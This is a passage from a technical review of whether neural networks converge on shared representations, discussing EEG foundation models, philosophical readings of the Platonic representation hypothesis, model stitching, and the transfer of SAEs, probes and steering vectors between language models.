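Models of electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, depend much less on web data. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 such models from five families with different architectures, objectives and training data, although at least one family, NeuroLM, also aims to connect EEG with language. The study used recordings of six people watching three hours of a television comedy, divided into 1,080 ten-second windows.

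Measuring similarity on brain activity requires a different baseline because the activity changes slowly, so windows close in time look alike to almost any model. In an extreme case, each window's five nearest neighbours in both models are the windows closest to it in time, and mutual kNN is 1. Shuffling the windows would give a baseline of about 0.005, so nearly all of the agreement would seem meaningful. Waehner and colleagues instead shift one model's whole sequence in time, wrapping the end round to the beginning. Adjacent windows remain adjacent, so the baseline in this case is also close to 1 and the calibrated agreement is close to zero. The world models' scores have no such correction, although successive states of a simulation also resemble each other.

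After the correction, all 78 comparisons between EEG models from different families exceeded chance on mutual kNN, and 75 did on CKA. On both measures, models agreed more with models from other families when linear probes on them could better predict standard properties of the signal, such as its power in different frequency bands. The number of parameters did not consistently predict agreement.

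These results are the best evidence here that networks can converge without learning from internet text and images. However, the test of model quality covers only simple properties of the signal, such as band power. Two models that both represent band power will probably place similar windows close together for that reason alone, much as simple features dominate the scores in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments. The results therefore show that better models agree on such properties, but not that they share anything more abstract.

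The EEG models agreed only modestly with vision and language models on the matching video frames and scene descriptions. Better EEG models agreed more with language models on CKA, but not consistently on mutual kNN, and the trend for vision models was weaker. Gröger and colleagues found the reverse for vision and language, where agreement on neighbours survived calibration and the trend in CKA mostly did not. Waehner and colleagues suggest that low-level sensory features dominate the EEG models' neighbourhoods, but did not test this. With 14 models, six viewers and one television series, the difference could also be an accident of the sample.

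### Reality or statistics of the data?

Huh and colleagues describe the end point of convergence as a representation of the joint distribution over the events in the world that generate the data. *Representing Beauty* (2025), an essay on aesthetics and AI, discusses this description. Several philosophical critics accept that representations are becoming more alike but reject Huh and colleagues' account of the end point.

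*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations cannot converge to a probability distribution over events, because the distribution isn't a representation. Knowledge of the distribution would be one, but the paper says Huh and colleagues don't explain what this knowledge consists of. This criticism is only partly fair, because their derivation specifies an ideal learner's kernel, which equals pointwise mutual information plus a constant.

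*Reality and Practice*, a paper at ICML 2026, starts from that kernel and argues that the mathematics is entirely relational, since it compares representations only through the similarities between inputs. The end point it identifies is a statistic of how often things occur together in the data, and the paper argues that the mathematics does not require the further claim that this statistic reflects an ideal reality. The paper proposes a reading based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which categories are useful groupings whose members resemble each other in overlapping ways. On this view, vision and language match because people use both in the same activities, under the same physical constraints. The shared geometry would then be a snapshot of human practice, which changes over time.

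The two readings coincide in the idealised world of the derivation, where every event leaves exactly one faithful record, but they differ when people's habits affect what the data contain. Suppose that "cloud" and "server" each appear in 1% of sentences. In older text they occur independently, so they appear together in 0.01% of sentences and their pointwise mutual information is 0. In newer text they appear together in 0.1% of sentences, so their pointwise mutual information is $\log 10=2.3$. An ideal learner trained on the older text would represent the words differently from one trained on the newer text, although each would match its own data exactly.

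A defender could reply that cloud computing is also part of reality, so the newer model has learned something true. That seems right, but if "reality" includes whatever people happen to write about, the hypothesis no longer predicts that networks trained on different data will converge. The experiments on images and labels fit the relational reading better, because changing what the networks were trained on changed their representations. They do not refute the Platonic reading, which concerns large models trained on data nearly as varied as the world. A network trained only on images of cells is far from meeting that condition.

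The other ICML paper, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), asks what makes a representation *about* one thing and not another. Philosophers of mind call one version of this the disjunction problem. Suppose a unit responds to gulls and also to white plastic bags on the beach. It could represent gulls and sometimes make mistakes, or it could correctly represent "gull or white bag". Both descriptions fit all of the unit's responses, so correlations between responses and inputs can't show which is right. A matching unit in a second network will also respond to the bags, so the match doesn't settle the question either.

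The paper links this problem to the findings of Gröger and colleagues, which it takes as a sign that some apparent convergence may come from spurious correlations. The link is weaker than the paper suggests, because the connection between gulls and white bags is a real regularity in the pictures and would survive null calibration. *The Concept of Representation in ML* recommends a more active, task-based analysis, which suits the problem better. For example, if a network used the unit to predict where birds nest, "gull" would be the better description.

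### Features that come from the data

A feature can depend entirely on the training data and still be a real part of the network. Paulo and Belrose describe a latent for country names in Supreme Court citations. A model could hardly have learned the underlying feature without reading such citations, but interventions could still show whether the network uses the feature's direction. Someone who wants to understand one particular model therefore loses little if convergence comes from shared data.

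If convergence comes from shared training data, that is a bigger problem for researchers who hope to reuse one network's catalogue of features on every other network. A network trained mostly on simulated environments or scientific measurements might have few of the features that language models share, so researchers would have to check whether an existing catalogue applied.

Shared training data also weaken the evidence for Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that networks naturally arrive at human concepts. Text consists of human concepts put into words, and photographs reflect what people find worth looking at, so a network trained on either can learn concepts such as "tree" or "wedding" even if they are not natural units for every learner. Agreement among networks trained on data that people did not select or describe would be better evidence. The EEG models come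 closest to this, but so far they have been shown to share mostly simple signal properties, which few people would recognise as everyday concepts.

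## Do findings about one network carry over to another?

Even if shared training data explain much of the similarity between networks, a researcher who has found a feature in one network still wants to know whether the finding holds in another. The most direct test is transfer, in which the researcher takes something from one network, such as its activations, a probe, a steering vector or an SAE, and checks whether it still works in the other. Similarity scores use only the activations, whereas a transferred component has to work with the second network's later layers.

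### Model stitching

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced a test of this kind, model stitching, for image classifiers in 2015. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a layer in network A, the sender, and a layer in network B, the receiver.
2. Connect the early layers of A to the late layers of B through a small new layer, the stitch.
3. Freeze all the original weights and train only the stitch on a task, such as classifying images.
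4. Compare the combined network's accuracy on new images with B's own accuracy. If the combination does at least as well, researchers call the two networks compatible at that layer.

The stitch has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues used a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map at every position in the image, with a rescaling step before and after.

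Lenc and Vedaldi found that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Bansal and colleagues stitched networks of the same design that differed in their random seed or training, and argued that networks with very different internal representations would fail this test. Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Model Stitching*, extended the method to networks of different designs. Surprisingly, they found that stitching a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of another could also reach high accuracy, although the earlier layer normally receives activations that have been processed much less.

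### Stitching networks that have nothing in common

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested stitching on networks known to rely on different information. They put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit, so either the colour or the shape identified the digit. One network had learned to use only colour and another only shape. Stitching the colour network into the shape network gave higher accuracy than the shape network alone at every layer they tried.

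The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained and tested a stitch on plain patches of colour with no digit in them. The receiver was a network that classified grey digits with 99% accuracy. The stitched network labelled the patches with 100% accuracy at every layer, for example by calling every red patch a zero.

A linear map can do this because it only has to move clusters of points. Suppose the sender represents red as (2, 0) and green as (0, 1), and the receiver's later layers label (1, 3) as "zero" and (4, 1) as "one". The matrix with rows (0.5, 4) and (1.5, 1) sends red to "zero" and green to "one". With ten classes and at least ten neurons, if the ten cluster centres are linearly independent, there is a matrix that sends them to any ten chosen points. Kornblith and colleagues' objection to measures that are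 unaffected by linear maps applies here too.

The table gives some of the other results from Smith and colleagues, at the layer where stitching worked best.

| Sender | Receiver | Stitched accuracy | Receiver on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in clusters, with no network | ImageNet classifier | 100% | 76% |
| ImageNet classifier, ten classes | Birdsong classifier | 88% | 78% |
| Classifier trained on images without useful texture | ImageNet classifier | 49% | 76% |

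They also stitched a digit classifier to itself with every label shifted by one, so that the network's representation of a 7 had to serve as its representation of an 8. This also worked, especially in later layers. Accuracy fell when they added more noise around each random cluster, which supports their explanation that stitching succeeds largely because the representations are well clustered.

These experiments show that a successful stitch does not establish shared information. Most of them trained the stitch on a task the receiver had never learned, which Bansal and colleagues did not do, so the experiments don't show that published stitching results are wrong. A failed stitch is also inconclusive, since training may have missed a suitable map.

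*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the problem to standard stitching, which does not account for the differences between inputs that each network ignores, such as differences in shape for a network that relies on colour. The paper adds a test of backward compatibility to the usual forward test, and reports that the two together can distinguish networks that use different cues. It also reports that the method substantially reduces the problem of stitches exploiting cues that neither network had learned to use.

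### Matching without a trained stitch

In 2022, Moschella and colleagues proposed relative representations, which avoid the problem of a stitch learning too much because they don't require training one. The researcher chooses a few inputs as anchors and describes every other input by its cosine similarity to each anchor. In the earlier example of a network and its rotated copy, let the anchors be the French question and the French statement. The English statement then has the relative representation (−1, 0) in both networks, although its activations are (−1, −1) in one and (0, −1.41) in the other. A classifier trained on the first network's relative representations would work unchanged on the second's.

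Relative representations transfer between two networks only if the angles between texts' representations are the same in both, which the theorem of Roeder and colleagues does not guarantee. In the example with that theorem, if text 1 were the anchor, the relative representation of text 2 would be 0 in network 1 and −0.71 in network 2. Successful transfer is therefore evidence that the networks match more closely than a linear relation requires.

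Anchors are a small set of paired data, because the researcher must know which inputs to the two networks correspond. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) translates without pairs between text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. The method relies on cycle consistency, which means that a vector translated into the other space and back should return to where it started.

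Cycle consistency alone cannot identify the right translation. A map that swapped all the French vectors with all the German ones would also satisfy it, as long as the reverse map swapped them back. So the translated vectors must also have the same distribution as the other model's real vectors. If both sets formed round Gaussian clouds, any rotation would satisfy both conditions. Unpaired translation can therefore succeed only if the two clouds have similar, irregular shapes. This makes its success better evidence of shared geometry than the success of a stitch trained on labels. However, the shapes could be similar because both models learn from human text.

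Schnaus and colleagues (2025) matched images to words without any captions, by comparing distances within each modality. Suppose three photographs are at distances of 1, 4 and 5 from one another, and the words "dog", "cat" and "tram" are at distances of 2 (dog–cat), 8 (dog–tram) and 10 (cat–tram). Only one assignment of words to photographs makes the two sets of distances proportional. But Schnaus and colleagues used CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, which have 100 categories each, and Koepke and colleagues object that such results do not scale to real-world data. The coarse structure that the modalities share is enough to tell a hundred kinds of object apart, but not millions of captioned photographs.

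### Moving features between sizes of one model

In language models, researchers can use a stricter kind of stitch, trained to reproduce the receiving model's activations instead of to solve a task. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They trained affine maps in both directions between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, with a penalty that encouraged the two maps to undo each other.

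When the early layers of GPT-2 small fed the late layers of GPT-2 medium, the next-token prediction loss was 3.08 (lower is better), compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one. The same combination of Gemma-2 2B and 9B had a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model alone and 2.36 for the 9B model. The larger model's later layers could use the smaller one's activations, but the combined model predicted no better than the smaller model alone.

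The same maps can move a whole SAE. To apply a small model's SAE to a large model, Chen and colleagues map the large model's activation down, apply the SAE and map the reconstruction back up. All the maps are affine, so the result is itself an SAE for the large model:

$$W^{enc}_{large}=W^{enc}_{small}P_\downarrow,\qquad W^{dec}_{large}=P_\uparrow W^{dec}_{small},$$

where $P_\downarrow$ and $P_\uparrow$ are the matrices of the two maps. The transferred SAEs were better than random ones but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the large model. In the Gemma pair, the share of variance left unexplained went from 0.21 to 0.42. Part of the loss is unavoidable, since the transferred directions can span at most 2,304 of the large model's 3,584 dimensions. Transfer was still useful as a starting point. In the Pythia pair, training from the transferred SAE needed 30–50% less computation to explain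 about 90% of the variance.

On average over eight classification datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70m and applied to mapped activations from Pythia-160m was about as accurate as one trained on Pythia-160m itself. Steering vectors transferred less reliably. They could make a Gemma model answer in another language, but they worked well for some languages and badly for others, and tended to work better for more common ones. Vectors for following instructions about format transferred less well.

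Chen and colleagues also examined which SAE features carried over. They used a language model to rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, then classed features that stayed active on all versions as structural and the rest as semantic. Structural features transferred more consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. A larger model may therefore use its extra dimensions mainly for more specific subjects. If so, an auditor who relied on an inventory copied from the small model would miss the features for those subjects.

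Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, also worked with Gemma-2. They moved steering vectors from the 2B model to the 9B model and compared them with the 9B model's own vectors on multiple-choice tasks. For most tasks, the two sets of vectors had highly correlated effects on the model's answers. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted the map between two models without using any text. They applied least squares to the models' unembedding vectors, which score each possible next token. Steering vectors moved from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version had effects similar to those of the originals in most cases.

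Bello and colleagues offer a further piece of evidence that is much weaker than it looks. They fitted a linear map from the 9B model's SAE dictionary to the 2B model's, and the remaining error was about 114, far below the error for random matrices. Each dictionary has 16,384 directions. If these have length 1, as SAE directions usually do, two unrelated sets of random directions would leave an error of about

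$$\sqrt{16{,}384\times\Big(1-\frac{3{,}584}{16{,}384}\Big)}\approx 113 .$$

The random matrices presumably had larger entries, which would explain their larger error. The fit pairs latents by their positions in the two dictionaries, which are arbitrary, so it probably would not find a relation even if one exists. The steering results don't depend on this comparison.

### Reading and changing a concept in other families

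Models from one family share a tokenizer and training data. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) moved directions among Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, which come from different developers. They fitted the maps between models on neutral text unrelated to truthfulness and sentiment, the concepts they tested.

Probes and steering vectors need different maps. Steering adds a displacement $\delta$ to the activations, so the forward map $M_{A\to B}$ carries it to $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$. A probe $w$ instead turns an activation into a score. To use A's probe on B, one first estimates A's activation from B's with the reverse map:

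$$w\cdot h_A\approx w\cdot(M_{B\to A}h_B+b)=(M_{B\to A}^\top w)\cdot h_B+\text{constant}.$$

The transferred probe is therefore $M_{B\to A}^\top w$.

Probes lost less in transfer than steering vectors did. Sadeghi and Becker measured a probe by the probability that it scores a random example with the concept above a random example without it, where 0.5 is chance. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance part of the score of the target network's own probe. If that probe scored 0.97, for example, a transferred probe that kept 85% would score 0.90. Transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, and in 11 of 12 comparisons this share was smaller than the share the probes kept.

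The gap is less certain than these ranges suggest. Differences look smaller when probe scores are near the maximum, and on a scale that corrects for this, the probes kept only 65–79%. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The maps also fitted the texts about the concepts less well than the neutral texts, so some of the loss may come from the maps rather than the models.

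Within a single model, too, the direction that best detected a concept was not the one that best changed it. For truthfulness, when both directions disturbed unrelated text equally, shifting activations along the best probe's direction moved the models' answers only 21–64% as much as shifting them along the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. Two networks may therefore use a concept differently even if it can be read from both.

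### Rotating word vectors into other models

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared directions by their effect on the output. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many contexts. They then fitted a rotation between two models' sets of word directions and tested it on words left out of the fit.

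A direction that promotes "dog" should also promote "puppy" more than "carburettor". Across 56 pairings of language models from different families, Murphy and Brostow compared these side effects for a direction rotated from one model into another and for the receiving model's own direction. The rank correlation was 0.78 at middle layers and 0.72 at late ones. An unrestricted linear map did slightly better, at 0.85 and 0.78, and a rotation fitted on mismatched words scored no better than zero. But a linear map fitted only on the unembedding vectors reached 0.68, so much of the agreement concerns the models' output vocabularies.

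A rotation did almost as well as an unrestricted linear map, which is surprising because the identifiability theorem allows any invertible linear map. Murphy and Brostow point out that these models rescale the activations to a standard length before each block uses them. Stretching the space unevenly would interfere with this step, so each network's angles are fixed. This explains why angles within one model are meaningful, but not why two models have similar angles.

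They also rotated word directions into image classifiers that had never seen text, using about 585 class names to fit the rotation and 120 other classes to test it. All 437 pairs of a classifier and a language model showed a positive effect, both from language model to classifier and from classifier to language model. A word's rotated direction raised the odds of the matching class about 20-fold relative to the other classes. On the log-odds scale, this was 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction. About two-thirds of the rotated direction's effect also applied to closely related classes.

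The classifiers were still exposed to some language indirectly through their class labels. Consistent with this, Murphy and Brostow found no such agreement for DINOv2 or its successor, DINOv3, both trained without labels.

The table compares the transfers between language models and the transfer to image classifiers.

| Transfer | Relation between the models | What the map needed | What survived |
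|---|---|---|---|
| Bello and colleagues, steering vectors | Two sizes of Gemma-2 | 10 million tokens | Effects highly correlated with the target's own on most tasks |
| Sadeghi and Becker, probes | Three families | 12,800 neutral texts | 81–91% of above-chance performance |
| Sadeghi and Becker, steering vectors | Three families | 12,800 neutral texts | 44–93% of the effect |
| Murphy and Brostow, word directions | Five families | 6,000 words | Rank correlation of 0.72–0.78 with the target's own side effects |
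| Murphy and Brostow, words to image classifiers | No text in the classifiers' training | About 585 class names | 23% of the effect |

### Identical outputs, different insides

Networks can also produce identical outputs while their internal representations are organised very differently, as Kumar and colleagues showed in 2025. They call one kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. In it, separate parts of the network handle pieces of what could be one concept (fractured), and changing one property also disturbs others that should be independent of it (entangled).

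Suppose two networks draw the same face. One has a single direction that controls how far both eyes are open. The other has a separate direction for each eye, and its left-eye direction also shifts the mouth. Comparing the finished drawings would not reveal this difference, and neither would a stitch that only had to reproduce the drawing. To find it, a researcher would have to change the first network's direction, make the corresponding change in the second, and compare all the effects.

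### What a convincing transfer needs

A transfer result is evidence of shared features only if it includes a comparison with an untrained network. If the map also works on random weights, the result comes from the map or the later layers. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests measuring this "unwanted learning" by stitching from a randomly initialised network. When Murphy and Brostow replaced the trained blocks of the image classifiers with random ones, the steering effect fell from 6.39 to 1.81 on a logarithmic scale. Most of the effect depended on training, but more than a quarter did not.

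The researcher must also test the map on something it was not trained for. Smith and colleagues' stitches could connect colours to digits because they were trained to match each colour with a particular digit. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their map on neutral text, so it could not learn the answers in this way. Murphy and Brostow also tested their rotation on words and classes that they had left out of the fit. Ognev and colleagues found that labels written for one model's latents described another's, which is useful evidence for a similar reason, since the training did not reward agreement between labels.

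Finally, the intervention has to change the second network's behaviour more than an arbitrary one of the same size would. In a further experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards admitting that they did not know an answer. On questions where the models had been wrong and unsure, this raised the share of admissions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. A random direction that disturbed unrelated text as much raised it by only 7, 9 and 1 points. Directions taken from another model produced 30–79% of the increase from a model's own direction.

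Even a transfer that meets all these conditions may show only that the networks share a space because, as with matched latents, a linear map carries over arbitrary mixtures of features as well as real units. To show that two networks share particular units, a researcher would have to find that the units' directions transfer better than random mixtures of those directions. None of these experiments included that comparison, although Chen and colleagues found that structural features transfer more consistently than semantic ones, which suggests that the quality of transfer depends on the direction.
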